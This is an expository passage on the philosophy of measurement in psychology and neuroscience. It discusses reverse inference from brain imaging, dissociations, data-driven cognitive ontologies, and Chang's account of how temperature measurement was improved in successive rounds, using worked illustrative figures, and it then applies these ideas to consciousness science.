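To calculate that a region is active in 60 per cent of attention tasks, somebody must first decide which tasks are attention tasks. Suppose the invented figures come from 200 studies. Half have the label "attention", and of these, 50 used spatial cueing and 50 used conflict tasks such as the Stroop task. The region was active in 45 of the cueing studies, 15 of the conflict studies and 30 of the 100 remaining studies. The table shows what happens if researchers change their minds about the labels:

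| What counts as attention | Active in attention studies | Active in other studies | Probability of attention, from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing and conflict tasks | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Cueing tasks only | 45 of 50 | 45 of 150 | 0.75 |
| Conflict tasks only | 15 of 50 | 75 of 150 | 0.38 |

The recordings are the same in every row, but activity in the region is evidence for attention under the first two definitions and evidence against it under the third. A researcher can't use the 0.67 to find out whether conflict tasks engage attention, because she would have to answer that question before she could calculate the number.

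Poldrack saw a version of this problem in BrainMap, which divided language into speech, syntax and three other parts, and memory into explicit, implicit and working memory, but had only one category for attention. He thought such coarse labels were unlikely to match how the mind is organized, and called for a detailed cognitive ontology that many scientists would build together, as biologists had done for genes. Finer labels would help a researcher distinguish spatial cueing from the Stroop task, but she could not use them to decide whether both belong under "attention".

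Larger databases and better statistics don't remove the need for labels either. *Decoders* are programs that learn to infer a task or mental process from a whole pattern of brain activity. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* presents them as a possible basis for reverse inference, because an ordinary analysis can show that a task activates an area but not that the activity is specific to the process being studied. But a decoder trained on studies labelled "attention" learns what those studies have in common, which might include key presses or a striped patch on a screen.

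Researchers can also strengthen a reverse inference by raising the prior with evidence from behaviour. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people considering moral dilemmas, and inferred from the active regions that "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone to their death to save several others, engaged emotion more. They also found that people took longer to call such an act appropriate than inappropriate, and the reverse for impersonal dilemmas, which they interpreted as a sign of emotional conflict. Poldrack accepts that the two findings together make a better case than the scans alone, provided that the response times do reflect emotional conflict. But inferring a mental process from response times is also a reverse inference, and Poldrack points out that inferences from behaviour have the same limits. When Posner inferred attention from a fast key press, he needed to know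 how often people respond quickly for other reasons, such as needing less evidence before they respond.

### Dividing memory by damage

Brain damage can separate abilities that a single word had grouped together. In 1953 a surgeon treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. could hardly form new memories of events. Yet when the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over several days without remembering that he had practised. Psychologists call it a *dissociation* when damage impairs one ability and spares another.

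H.M.'s case is good evidence that remembering new events depends on brain tissue that isn't needed for learning to trace in a mirror. It doesn't show that there are two kinds of memory, because remembering events might demand more of the same system. Suppose that learning a skill takes 20 per cent of the system's capacity and remembering an event takes 50 per cent. A patient left with 30 per cent after brain damage could still learn the skill but couldn't remember the event.

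A second patient with the opposite pattern would count against this explanation, since damage to one system could not make a patient fail the easier task but pass the harder one. Together, the two cases form a *double dissociation*, which shows only that each task depends on something the other does not. That something may not be a separate capacity. A deaf person can't report which of two voices said a word, and a blind person can't report which of two lights flashed, but we would not conclude that hearing and vision use different kinds of attention. Both tasks might use the same system to select a target but receive information through different senses.

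Researchers can also dissociate two measures of one construct. For example, silencing the superior colliculus impaired monkeys' detection but left the cue's effect on neurons in MT and MST intact. This result did not show whether detection or the cue's effect on neurons was the better measure of attention.

### Dividing memory by imaging

Imaging researchers have studied memory for events in two ways. In laboratory studies, people learn material such as a list of words and are later tested on it. In autobiographical studies, they recall events from their own lives. Kathleen McDermott and colleagues compared published results from both kinds of study in 2009 and found that the two involved largely different brain regions. The usual laboratory task may therefore be a poor guide to how people remember a holiday or a wedding.

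*Autobiographical Memory Disturbances in Depression*, a review, draws on six meta-analyses of autobiographical memory in healthy people. It lists the hippocampus, the outer temporal lobe and several frontal areas among the regions involved, but notes that the first meta-analysis had mixed studies of both kinds. A researcher who accepted this list as the regions for "autobiographical memory" would also be accepting an earlier decision about which tasks to count.

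Researchers can use qualitatively different patterns of brain activity to decide between theories of cognition, which Henson (2006) calls *forward inference*. Suppose one theory holds that recognizing a studied word and recalling a wedding use the same single process, but recalling the wedding uses it more. Every region that serves this process should then be more active for the wedding. If one region is instead more active for the wedding and another for the word, the tasks must differ in at least one process, and not only in how much they use a shared one. This assumes that the brain carries out the same process in the same places in both tasks.

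However, the difference in brain activity might come from the tasks rather than from two kinds of memory. Most laboratory studies ask people only whether they have seen an item before, while autobiographical studies ask them to recall an event, which is usually older, more personal and easier to picture. Any of these differences could activate additional regions. To attribute the contrast to two kinds of memory, researchers would have to match the tasks in these respects or vary them one at a time.

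*The left posterior angular gyrus is engaged by autobiographical recall not object-semantics* describes a more closely matched comparison. Participants spoke in every condition, describing either a personal memory or their general knowledge of a kind of event or an object. The left angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain, was strongly active for personal memories. For general events, the activity was weaker and confined to the front part of the region, and for objects, the back part was not active. Speech is unlikely to explain these differences because people spoke in all three conditions. Further analysis found that answers with more autobiographical detail accounted for much of the activity, so the amount of detail might matter as well as the kind of memory.

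Damage and imaging therefore provide different evidence. If damage to a region impairs a task, we have reason to think the task depends on that region or on connections that pass through it. A region may be active during a task without being necessary for it. But imaging can show the whole brain in healthy people, whereas strokes and surgery seldom damage exactly the tissue that a psychologist wants to test.

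### Deriving the categories from the data

Dissociations test existing distinctions. A more ambitious proposal is to derive the distinctions from brain data. In *Mining the Brain for a New Taxonomy of the Mind* (2015), the philosopher Michael Anderson separated three attitudes to revising the cognitive ontology. Conservatives expect small adjustments to be enough. Moderates would use brain data to merge, split or eliminate existing categories. Radicals expect those categories to correspond so poorly to the brain that they would build new ones.

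The Cognitive Atlas, an online project that Poldrack and others described in 2011, is useful to all three. Its contributors enter mental concepts and tasks and state how these are related, for example that a certain comparison in a certain task measures response inhibition. This makes disagreements about labels easier to find. The entries record what researchers believe, so the Atlas can't by itself show that a concept corresponds to anything in the brain.

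Anderson favours a more radical method. Researchers give each brain region a profile that records how often it is active in many kinds of task. One region might be active in 40 per cent of attention studies, 35 per cent of language studies and 5 per cent of emotion studies. They then look for a small number of dimensions that reproduce the profiles of all the regions. A dimension that combined parts of what we now call attention and language would be a candidate for a new psychological category.

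Poldrack and two colleagues had tried something similar in 2009. They trained a decoder on brain data from some people and used it to identify which of eight tasks other people were doing. It was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for guessing. They then extracted six dimensions from the patterns that distinguished the tasks. To interpret these dimensions, they compared them with an existing list of mental processes.

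Beam and colleagues worked on a much larger scale in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (2021). They combined the texts of nearly 20,000 imaging articles with the brain locations the articles reported. A computer program grouped brain structures by the words for mental functions that tended to accompany them, so each category linked a set of structures to a set of words. The researchers then checked these links in articles they had kept out of the analysis, and the links held up better than those based on two expert frameworks, one from neuroscience and one from psychiatry.

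This is a real test, because categories that only fit chance patterns in the first set of articles should have done badly on the second. It also shows that some ways of grouping mental functions predict the imaging literature better than others. But the words came from researchers describing their own experiments, so a category can replicate because researchers share a habit of speech. If most of them wrote "attention" about both spatial cueing and the Stroop task in the first set of articles, they would probably do so in the second set too.

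Other researchers avoid text and start from brain activity alone. Gessell (2021), in *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, discusses a study by Chen and colleagues that analysed hundreds of scans of people at rest. A statistical method separated the activity into four networks without using any psychological categories. The researchers then gave the networks names from the old ontology, "auditory", "control", "default mode" and "visual", because earlier studies had found similar networks during tasks.

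In *Framework for Brain-Derived Dimensions of Psychopathology*, Lett, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) pursue the same aim in psychiatry, looking for dimensions of mental disorder in brain data instead of starting from the usual diagnoses.

### The reification objection

The philosophers Joseph McCaffrey and Edouard Machery objected in 2016 that Anderson's method involves *reification*, the mistake of treating a mathematical summary as a real thing. For example, the activity of two brain regions might correlate at 0.6 across many tasks. Principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce data to fewer dimensions, would replace the two measurements with a single score, essentially their average, that preserves 80 per cent of the variation. If the correlation were only 0.1, the score would still preserve 55 per cent. Principal component analysis always returns a first component, so finding one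 is no evidence that a single mental process lies behind the activity.

Borsboom (2006) makes the same point about personality tests. Principal component analysis of personality scores often yields five components, which some psychologists have described as biological tendencies that cause people's answers. But mathematically, the answers determine the components.

The components also depend on which tasks went into the analysis. If a database held ten times as many language studies as emotion studies, its main components would probably distinguish kinds of language better than kinds of emotion. That difference might reflect what scientists could get funding for rather than how the brain is organized.

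A defender of the radical approach can accept all this and treat the dimensions as hypotheses. Suppose one dimension groups spatial cueing with a language task that nobody had thought was related. Researchers could then check whether a drug or injury that impairs the first also impairs the second, and whether a new task that the dimension is supposed to describe activates the predicted regions. If the predictions came true, it would be hard to dismiss the dimension as a mere summary. McCaffrey and Machery's objection therefore works against anyone who stops at the analysis but is weaker against someone who tests the dimensions.

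### Two models of brain and behaviour

Researchers could also use a statistical model that specifies how an attribute is related to the brain. Rogier Kievit and colleagues proposed this in 2011, when they turned two philosophical theories of mind into models that can be tested against data.

The first theory, *identity theory*, holds that a mental attribute is an attribute of the brain. If so, brain measures and behaviour scores are two ways of measuring one thing. In this theory's model, differences in the attribute cause differences in both. The second theory, *supervenience*, holds that two people can't differ in a mental attribute without differing in their brains, but that people with different brains can have the same attribute to the same degree. For example, two people might have equally good attentional control, one because of a large frontal region and the other because of strong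 connections. In this theory's model, the brain measures together make up the attribute, which then affects behaviour.

Suppose that attentional control correlates 0.8 and 0.7 with two task scores, and 0.6 and 0.5 with measures of two brain regions. These are invented figures, and the models then imply the following correlations:

| Correlation between | One attribute causes all the measures | The brain measures compose the attribute |
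|---|---|---|
| Task 1 and task 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Task 1 and region 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Task 1 and region 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Task 2 and region 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Task 2 and region 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Region 1 and region 2 | 0.30 | Not fixed (could be 0) |

The models differ only in the last row. If one attribute causes both brain measures, their correlation must be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the measures together make up the attribute, they need not correlate at all, just as income and education can both contribute to social status without rising together. A correlation near 0.30 would therefore favour the first model, because only that model requires it, and a correlation near 0 would favour the second. The second model can fit more easily because it allows many values, and a fair comparison must account for that.

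Both models would be wrong if region 1 correlated only with task 1 and region 2 only with task 2, because no single attribute could produce that pattern, whether it caused the brain measures or consisted of them. This may be the more useful result for deciding whether to split a construct.

Kievit and colleagues applied the models to intelligence and personality tests combined with brain measures. According to a summary of Kievit's thesis by IOPS, a graduate school for psychometrics, he concluded that supervenience best fits both theory and data. *HIT on the Psychometric Approach* (2011), a commentary, agrees that philosophical claims about mind and brain should matter to current research, but disagrees with testing identity against supervenience in this way.

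The test may not show whether identity theory is true. People with large heads generally have larger brain regions, so two regions might correlate at 0.60 when the first model predicts 0.30. The model would fail, but identity theory could still be true, because the extra correlation would come from head size and not attention. Two regions might also be almost uncorrelated because the scanner measured them badly. The test's result depends on which measures are used and how the model relates them, and a philosophical theory does not specify which measures to use.

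Both models also have the limits of any common factor. They describe differences between people rather than what happens within one person. If both tasks mostly measured speed, the better-fitting model would show how the brain relates to speed, whatever researchers called the factor.

### A neuroscientist who believed Kant

Gessell uses an invented neuroscientist, Hermann, to argue that brain data can't justify a whole cognitive ontology. Hermann secretly believes that Immanuel Kant described the mind correctly in the 1780s. He scans people while they read and think about propositions, and finds regions for Kant's faculty of judgment, with separate areas for judgments of quality and of relation. When his colleagues demand behavioural evidence, he provides that too. His studies are as rigorous as theirs but use incompatible categories. His colleagues can't dismiss his work without casting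 doubt on their own, because they used the same methods.

Gessell thinks a real Hermann would succeed, because any two tasks that differ at all will produce some difference in the brain. Finding a brain correlate for a concept is therefore very little evidence that the concept is right. He recommends *instrumentalism*, the view that we should treat psychological categories as tools and choose whichever are most useful for a purpose, without assuming that one set is true.

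Gessell thinks more sophisticated statistics would not help, because a decoder could learn to distinguish Kant's judgments of quality from his judgments of relation just as it learns to distinguish attention from memory. He also does not think that Hermann merely exploits weak reverse inferences, since collecting more studies within one ontology would not justify choosing that ontology.

Critics might answer that every scientific theory goes beyond its data, so psychology is no worse off than physics. Gessell replies that psychologists have repeatedly replaced their basic concepts, and that very different schemes describe behaviour well today. For example, a personality inventory developed in China includes "Ren Qing" (a concern with relationships and mutual obligations), "Harmony" and "Face", which belong to a factor that other personality theories do not capture. He suspects that in some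 cases there may be no fact about which scheme is right.

The story shows convincingly that correlates are too easy to find. Its stronger claim, that Kant's categories would do as well as current ones, is untested, because Hermann's experiments are fictional and nobody has run them. His decoder might distinguish judgments of quality from judgments of relation in one set of sentences and then fail on new sentences, or on pictures. This is a hard test for real research too. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* reported in 2017 little evidence that most decoders worked across new laboratories, experimental designs and groups of people. If Hermann's categories failed this test and his colleagues' categories passed, his colleagues would have a reason to prefer their own that did not assume those categories were true.

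Beam and colleagues' comparison was a test of this kind, and some frameworks performed better than others. Gessell could fairly reply that it ranked only the frameworks it included, using articles by researchers who had designed their tasks with current concepts in mind. A better result therefore supports one ontology over its rivals without showing that it is the right one. Gessell thinks that some radical projects may do better, particularly those that start from the evolution of simple behaviour and build new categories from there, but he considers it too early to judge them.

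Mausfeld (2012), in *On Some Unwarranted Tacit Assumptions in Cognitive Neuroscience*, questions why neurons should have a privileged place in explaining the mind. He quotes the vision scientist Horace Barlow, who wrote in 1983 that "physiologists need to be told what the visual system does" before they can find out how it does it. The recordings from area V4 are a good example, because Luo and Maunsell could ask whether the neurons followed sensitivity or the criterion only after signal detection theory had separated the two. But the recordings then showed where the distinction mattered, and the result surprised them.

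### Are language and memory separate?

Brain data can leave much undecided about whether two constructs are distinct, as a recent attempt to apply it to language and memory shows. In *Language and/or memory*, Piai, Madan and Francken (2025) ask whether psychologists should treat the two as separate domains. They focus on retrieving words and retrieving memories of events, because finding the word "cow" for a picture seems to involve retrieving something from memory.

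Brain damage seems to separate memory from language. H.M. lost his memory for new events but, according to a 2001 study, kept his command of words and grammar. Other patients have lost language without a general decline in their thinking. Together these cases look like a double dissociation.

Closer testing makes the division between memory and language less clear. Hilverman and Duff asked three people with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus to name pictures. Standard tests had found no language problem in any of them, but compared with ten healthy people, they named fewer pictures correctly, said "I don't know" more often and had trouble with less familiar words. A combined analysis also found that people with primary progressive aphasia, a disease that mainly attacks language, did worse than healthy people on memory tests, even when the tests used images instead of words. Whether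 researchers conclude that damage has spared an ability thus depends on how closely they test it. However, the amnesia study had only three patients, and a disease that spreads through the brain may damage two separate systems.

Imaging is no more decisive. An automated analysis of published studies found a correlation of 0.37 between the maps of brain regions active in language studies and in memory studies. One could cite this as evidence of shared regions or of largely separate ones. Electrical recordings of language and memory are more alike. Both when people retrieve a word and when they recognize an item they have seen before, slow rhythms of about 2 to 8 cycles per second strengthen in the inner temporal lobe, and rhythms of about 8 to 25 weaken in outer temporal and frontal areas.

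Piai and colleagues first conclude from this similarity that people use the same neuronal infrastructure for both kinds of retrieval. Later in the paper they examine that claim and withdraw most of it. Similar rhythms could occur whether language is a kind of memory, depends on memory, influences it or shares a part with it, and the recordings do not support any one of these over the others. The claim also depends on the assumptions that rhythms are the right level of detail and that they are part of the mechanism at all, which raises the abstraction and boundary problems again.

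One of the studies they discuss contains a reverse inference that they don't single out. People remember pairs of words better when the words are easy to picture, such as "bike" and "rocket". An imaging study found that such pairs increased activity in the hippocampus during learning, and its researchers concluded that the benefit came from memory and not from language. This assumes that the hippocampus serves memory and not language, but Hilverman and Duff's patients, who had damage to the hippocampus, had trouble naming pictures. If the hippocampus also helps people find words, researchers can't tell from its activity whether the benefit came from memory or language.

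Piai and colleagues also polled the audience when they presented this material at a workshop in January 2024. Eighty-nine people took part, though not all answered every question. Most of those who answered thought that neither overlapping brain activity nor joint impairment after damage was a good criterion for calling the two kinds of retrieval one domain. The poll was informal, but the field relies on these kinds of evidence, and collecting more of it will not persuade people who reject both criteria.

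Piai and colleagues recommend that researchers say in advance which relationship they want to establish and what would count as evidence. To show that finding words depends on the hippocampus, for example, researchers would need patients with damage there, naming tests hard enough to reveal small deficits, and comparison patients with equally large damage elsewhere. They could answer that question without deciding whether language and memory are one domain. Piai and colleagues doubt that the larger question has a single answer and suggest that different purposes may call for different divisions. A speech therapist might want to know whether memory exercises help people recover lost words, while a theorist might want to know whether one model can explain both kinds of retrieval.

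## Improving a definition and its measure in successive rounds

If neither behaviour nor brain data can settle what a construct is, researchers can still start with a rough measure, use it, and correct it with what they learn. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*, which an episode of The HPS Podcast with him describes as using the results of inquiry to correct an imperfect starting position. His main example is temperature, where the method worked.

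### From touch to numbers

The first standard for temperature was touch, as in Cronbach and Meehl's account. People assumed that what feels hotter usually is hotter, but touch sometimes fails. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

The next standard was the thermoscope, a tube of fluid with no numbered scale. It could show that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much. Its users assumed that the fluid expands whenever it gets hotter, and they would have had to abandon that assumption if the fluid had regularly fallen in things that felt hotter. (Water does fail in this way, shrinking as it warms from 0 to about 4°C.) Once a thermoscope had agreed with touch in the clear cases, people could use it to correct touch in the lukewarm water. Chang calls this attitude to the older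 standard the "principle of respect". According to NYU's notes, the new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but may contradict it.

To add numbers, instrument makers needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman kept his own standards. Scientists proposed the congealing of aniseed oil, the melting of butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water that a still hand could bear. They could test these proposals without a numerical thermometer by checking whether a thermoscope returned to the same mark every time.

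Boiling water nearly failed this test. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc reported that it warms by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a vigorous boil. He suspected that dissolved air made water boil early, so he shook a flask for four weeks to remove the air, and the water then did not boil until 112.2°C. Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam rather than the water. Steam was much steadier, but around 1880 John Aitken found that it can cool below its usual condensing temperature if the air contains no dust. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air is dusty. Scientists could still use it because they now knew which conditions to maintain.

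Thermometer makers then divided the distance between two fixed points into equal degrees, which assumes that the liquid expands evenly. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers disagree between the fixed points, so at most one could be right. De Luc tried to find out which by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. On a scale with freezing at 0 and boiling at 80, the mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol 33.7 and the water 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury as the closest.

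De Luc's comparison could have gone against mercury, so it was a real test. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton rejected this assumption in 1808, and nobody could check it without a thermometer they already trusted.

### Regnault's test and Thomson's definition

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. He required all thermometers of one type to agree with each other, a requirement Chang calls *comparability*. The test assumes that a thing has only one temperature at a time. No experiment can prove this, but it is hard to see what we could mean by temperature if it were false.

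Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass agreed up to 100°C but disagreed at higher temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350°, one mercury thermometer read 360.5° and another read 354°. Regnault then filled two air thermometers to different densities, with pressures of about 763 and 583 mm of mercury at the freezing point. Up to about 340°, they never differed by more than 0.3°.

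According to NYU's notes, Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer, the kind of instrument he was discrediting. He used it to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. The tubes held little air and stayed fairly cool, so any error would have been small. The agreement between the final readings was also a check on the whole arrangement.

Regnault's test might not have singled out one type of thermometer, because every type could have failed, or two types could have passed and disagreed with each other. Even air thermometers could agree with one another and all be wrong by the same amount, and Mapping Ignorance describes Regnault's result as showing consistency, not ultimate correctness. A reliable cueing effect has passed a similar test, but it may still be an effect of surprise rather than attention.

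William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature without referring to any particular substance. In 1854 he considered an ideal engine that takes in heat Q₁ at a high temperature T₁, turns some of it into work, and gives out heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂. He defined the ratio of the temperatures by the ratio of the heats:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

For example, an ideal engine running between the boiling and freezing points of water would give off about 273 units of heat for every 373 it took in. Nobody can build such an engine, but Thomson argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same temperatures. He and James Joule estimated how far real gases depart from the ideal by measuring how much their temperature changes when they expand through a porous plug.

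They measured those changes with ordinary thermometers, so they were using the old scale to correct itself. This did little harm because the corrections were small. A 1 per cent error in measuring a 0.2° correction, for example, is only 0.002°. The scheme could still have failed, since thermometers using different gases might have disagreed even after correction. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a nineteenth-century paper, credits Joule and Thomson with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new scale.

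### Testing one part of a theory with another

The philosopher Clark Glymour gave a general account of such tests in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) and called them *bootstrap* tests. A researcher uses one part of a theory to calculate an unobserved quantity from the data, then uses that quantity to test another part. The test counts only if the data could have contradicted the part being tested.

Signal detection theory provides a good example. Suppose that an observer who reports whether a faint light appeared has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50. This gives a d′ of 1. Now the same observer sees two places, with a light in one of them, and has to choose which. According to the theory, the observer chooses the place with more evidence. On average the evidence is greater by d′ at the place with the light. Each place contributes its own random variation, with a standard deviation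 of 1, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The probability of a correct choice is then:

Φ(d′ / √2) = Φ(1 / 1.41) = 0.76

Here Φ is the inverse of z, so it converts a distance in standard deviations back into a proportion. The theory therefore predicts 76 per cent correct, but the observer might score 65 or 90.

Another theory gives a different prediction from the same data. In this theory, people either detect the light or guess, and they never "detect" a light that isn't there. This observer would then detect 68 per cent of the lights and guess "yes" half the time after detecting nothing (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.84). In the choice task, the observer would detect the light on 68 per cent of trials and guess correctly on half of the rest, for a total of 84 per cent correct.

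The two theories are easy to tell apart here only because the observer says "yes" so readily. With a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31, d′ is again 1, but the predictions are much closer, at 76 and 78 per cent. A researcher would need about 1,800 trials just to reduce the standard error to one percentage point. Encouraging the observer to say "yes" more often would be a better approach.

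The test would be circular if we calculated d′ and the criterion from one pair of rates and then used them to "predict" the same pair, because the prediction could never fail. Bissett and colleagues avoided this circularity by testing the race model on the speed of failed stops instead of their frequency.

If the observer scores 76 per cent, we have some reason to think that d′ is the same quantity in both tasks. That result would not show that d′ measures attention, because brighter lights would also raise d′.

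### Fechner's unit of sensation

In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner tried to measure the strength of sensations, such as how heavy a weight feels. He had no instrument or agreed unit for this. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (Luchetti, 2024) examines how he got started.

Fechner began with a finding by Ernst Heinrich Weber, that the smallest change a person can notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus. If the fraction is 3 per cent, a person holding 100 g notices an extra 3 g, but a person holding 200 g needs an extra 6 g. Fechner made this *just noticeable difference* his unit of sensation. Going from 100 g to 200 g takes about 23 such steps, and so does going from 200 g to 400 g. Each doubling of the weight therefore adds the same amount of sensation, which gives Fechner's law:

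E = k × log R

where E is the intensity of the sensation, R is the intensity of the stimulus and k is a constant.

Fechner had to assume that sensation is a quantity, that every just noticeable difference feels equally large, and that these differences add up as grams do. Critics objected that he had no independent evidence for these assumptions.

Luchetti points to another assumption, that all human bodies respond to a stimulus in much the same way. Fechner tested his law by comparing weights many times, using only himself as a subject. He could allow for changes in his own judgment by treating his errors statistically, but he could not allow for differences between his senses and other people's. Luchetti argues that the assumption of similar bodies kept the circle stable. Without it, Fechner could not have told whether two people who responded differently had different sensations or different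 nervous systems, because nobody at the time could observe the relevant processes in the brain.

In the twentieth century S. S. Stevens asked people to judge, for example, when one sound was twice as loud as another. He compared these judgments with just noticeable differences and concluded that the differences are not all equal in sensation. He replaced Fechner's law with a power law, in which each doubling of the stimulus multiplies the sensation by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount.

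Luchetti counts this as disproof of Fechner's unit, but Stevens had to make his own assumption, that when people call a sound twice as loud, their sensation is twice as strong. If Fechner was right about sensation, but the numbers people report grow exponentially with it, their reports would follow a power law exactly. Stevens's results show that the two scales conflict, but we need further evidence to say which is wrong. Luchetti notes that psychophysicists still debate whether the two laws are compatible.

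Luchetti nonetheless considers Fechner's scale a successful first round. It let researchers treat sensations mathematically and make precise predictions, which they could then use to test his unit. Fechner himself called his book a progress report and expected others to revise his choices. Luchetti's judgment relies on hindsight, though, so Fechner's first readers could not have used it to decide whether to trust the scale.

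Psychologists who study attention cannot set it to a known strength, the way Fechner could set the weight of a stimulus in grams. Luchetti warns that much of psychology depends on questionnaires, which people interpret in different ways, and that assuming people share a physiology is hard to justify when the aim is to measure differences between them.

In *Statistics is not measurement*, Uher (2025) goes further and argues that psychological test scores are not measurements at all. When we weigh apples on a scale, anyone can trace the result back to a standard kilogram. Their price is also a useful number, but it depends on the market as well as the apples. Uher thinks that test scores are like prices. Response times are less open to this objection than questionnaire scores, because a millisecond has a defined length. But the objection still applies when a researcher treats 40 ms as an amount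 of attention.

### Looking for order before assuming a scale

*The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* (Kellen et al., 2021) proposes that psychologists look for structural constraints in their data before they assume a scale. These constraints are patterns the data must show if a theory is true, whatever the exact relation between the score and the construct.

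The following invented results show why this matters. People do an easy task and a hard task, with and without a distractor:

| Task | Correct without distractor | Correct with distractor | Loss in percentage points | Loss in z units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 90% | 8 | 0.77 |
| Hard | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0.52 |

The distractor lowers accuracy more in the hard task when accuracy is measured in percentage points, but more in the easy task when it is measured in z units. The claim that hard tasks make people more distractible therefore depends on the choice of scale. If the distractor had lowered accuracy in one task and raised it in the other, that result would hold on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

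A researcher can test for a single underlying quantity in a similar way. Suppose attention alone determines how accurately and how fast people respond, and more attention improves both. Then no condition can produce more accurate but slower responses than another. If one does, at least one other quantity must be involved. This test requires no assumption about the size of a unit.

The prediction about choosing between two places also has a version with fewer assumptions. A researcher can use payments to make observers more or less ready to say "yes" and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each payment scheme. In signal detection theory, the area under the curve should equal the proportion of correct choices in the two-place task, even if the evidence isn't normally distributed. This version still assumes that the observer is unbiased between the two places and that the evidence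 from one is independent of the evidence from the other.

This approach keeps psychology at the thermoscope stage for longer, but it makes researchers less likely to build a theory on a difference that disappears when they change the scale.

### Two starting points in consciousness science

Iteration is harder when researchers disagree about which rough measure to start from. McKilliam (2025) argues in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that researchers studying consciousness, meaning subjective experience, disagree in this way. They mostly trust what people say about their experience in ordinary cases, but disagree about what to do when a report is doubtful or impossible to get, as with infants, animals and some brain-damaged patients.

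One strategy is to test theories of consciousness against each other and apply the winner to the difficult cases. McKilliam doubts that there will be a clear winner. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for planning, memory and other uses. Higher-order theories require the brain to represent its own mental states. Both kinds of process exist, so research on each will keep producing results. To find out which one accompanies consciousness, researchers need cases where the theories disagree, and those tend to be the cases where nobody is sure whether consciousness is present. Each side can then reasonably use its own theory to judge them.

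Even a winning theory might not let researchers answer the questions they want to use it for. For example, information travels widely through a garden snail's nervous system, but global workspace theory doesn't specify how widely it has to travel to count as global.

*A construct-first approach to consciousness science* (Fazekas, Cleeremans and Overgaard, 2023) describes a joint test that supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on. Integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far a system unifies information, had predicted lasting synchrony between certain visual areas. When the researchers did not find it, the theory's supporters suggested that there had been too few electrodes or that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies. Supporters of global workspace theory had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry the content of an experience. When the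 researchers found no trace there of the orientation of what people saw, these supporters suggested that the relevant neurons were too finely intermingled to detect. Any of these explanations may be true, but each side kept its theory and blamed an *auxiliary hypothesis*, an extra assumption that connects a theory to an experiment.

In the other strategy, iteration, researchers start with cases where people's reports are clear and look for abilities that go with consciousness in those cases. These seem to include overriding a response that a hidden prompt has prepared, and quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. If fish had the same abilities, and lost them when another image masked the stimulus, as people do, that would be evidence that fish are conscious too.

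Researchers could also use such signs to correct people's reports. Most people say they can picture things in their minds, and this shows in how their pupils respond and how much a frightening story affects them. If someone claimed to have vivid mental images but showed none of these signs, the report might be wrong.

McKilliam objects that iteration can lead to different results from different starting points. He illustrates this with Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. To solve x² − 2 = 0, one guesses a value x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1 gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414, and starting from 3 leads to the same answer. But starting from −1 leads to the other solution, about −1.414. Even guesses as close together as 0.1 and −0.1 lead to opposite solutions.

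Something similar may happen with *blindsight*. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet do better than chance when they have to guess what is there. Matthias Michel thinks researchers can use two rough standards to correct each other: people who respond meaningfully to something are more likely to be conscious of it, and people can usually tell what they are conscious of. The two standards conflict in blindsight. Michel trusts the patients' reports, while Ian Phillips argues that the patients have poor but conscious vision and are very reluctant to say so.

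Signal detection theory shows how that could be. An observer with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 2 would report only about 7 per cent of the lights, but would still choose correctly between two places 76 per cent of the time. Michel and Phillips disagree about whether an unreported light was conscious, and the calculation does not settle that. Researchers who start by trusting reports may be led in later rounds to the brain processes that make information available for report, while those who start by trusting correct guesses may end up with the processes that handle visual information in general.

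Early researchers had to separate temperature from the amount of heat, so it is slightly too simple to say, as McKilliam does, that temperature was easier because there was only one thing to find. They could tell the two apart because melting ice takes in heat while the reading of a thermometer in it stays the same. A defender of iteration could argue that researchers should likewise run the process from both starting points and give the two results different names. This would be useful, but it would not tell a doctor whether an unresponsive patient feels pain.

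McKilliam says he is optimistic about progress. He thinks researchers may agree more than they seem to about starting from people's reports, though he calls this speculative.

### Using a measure outside its usual range

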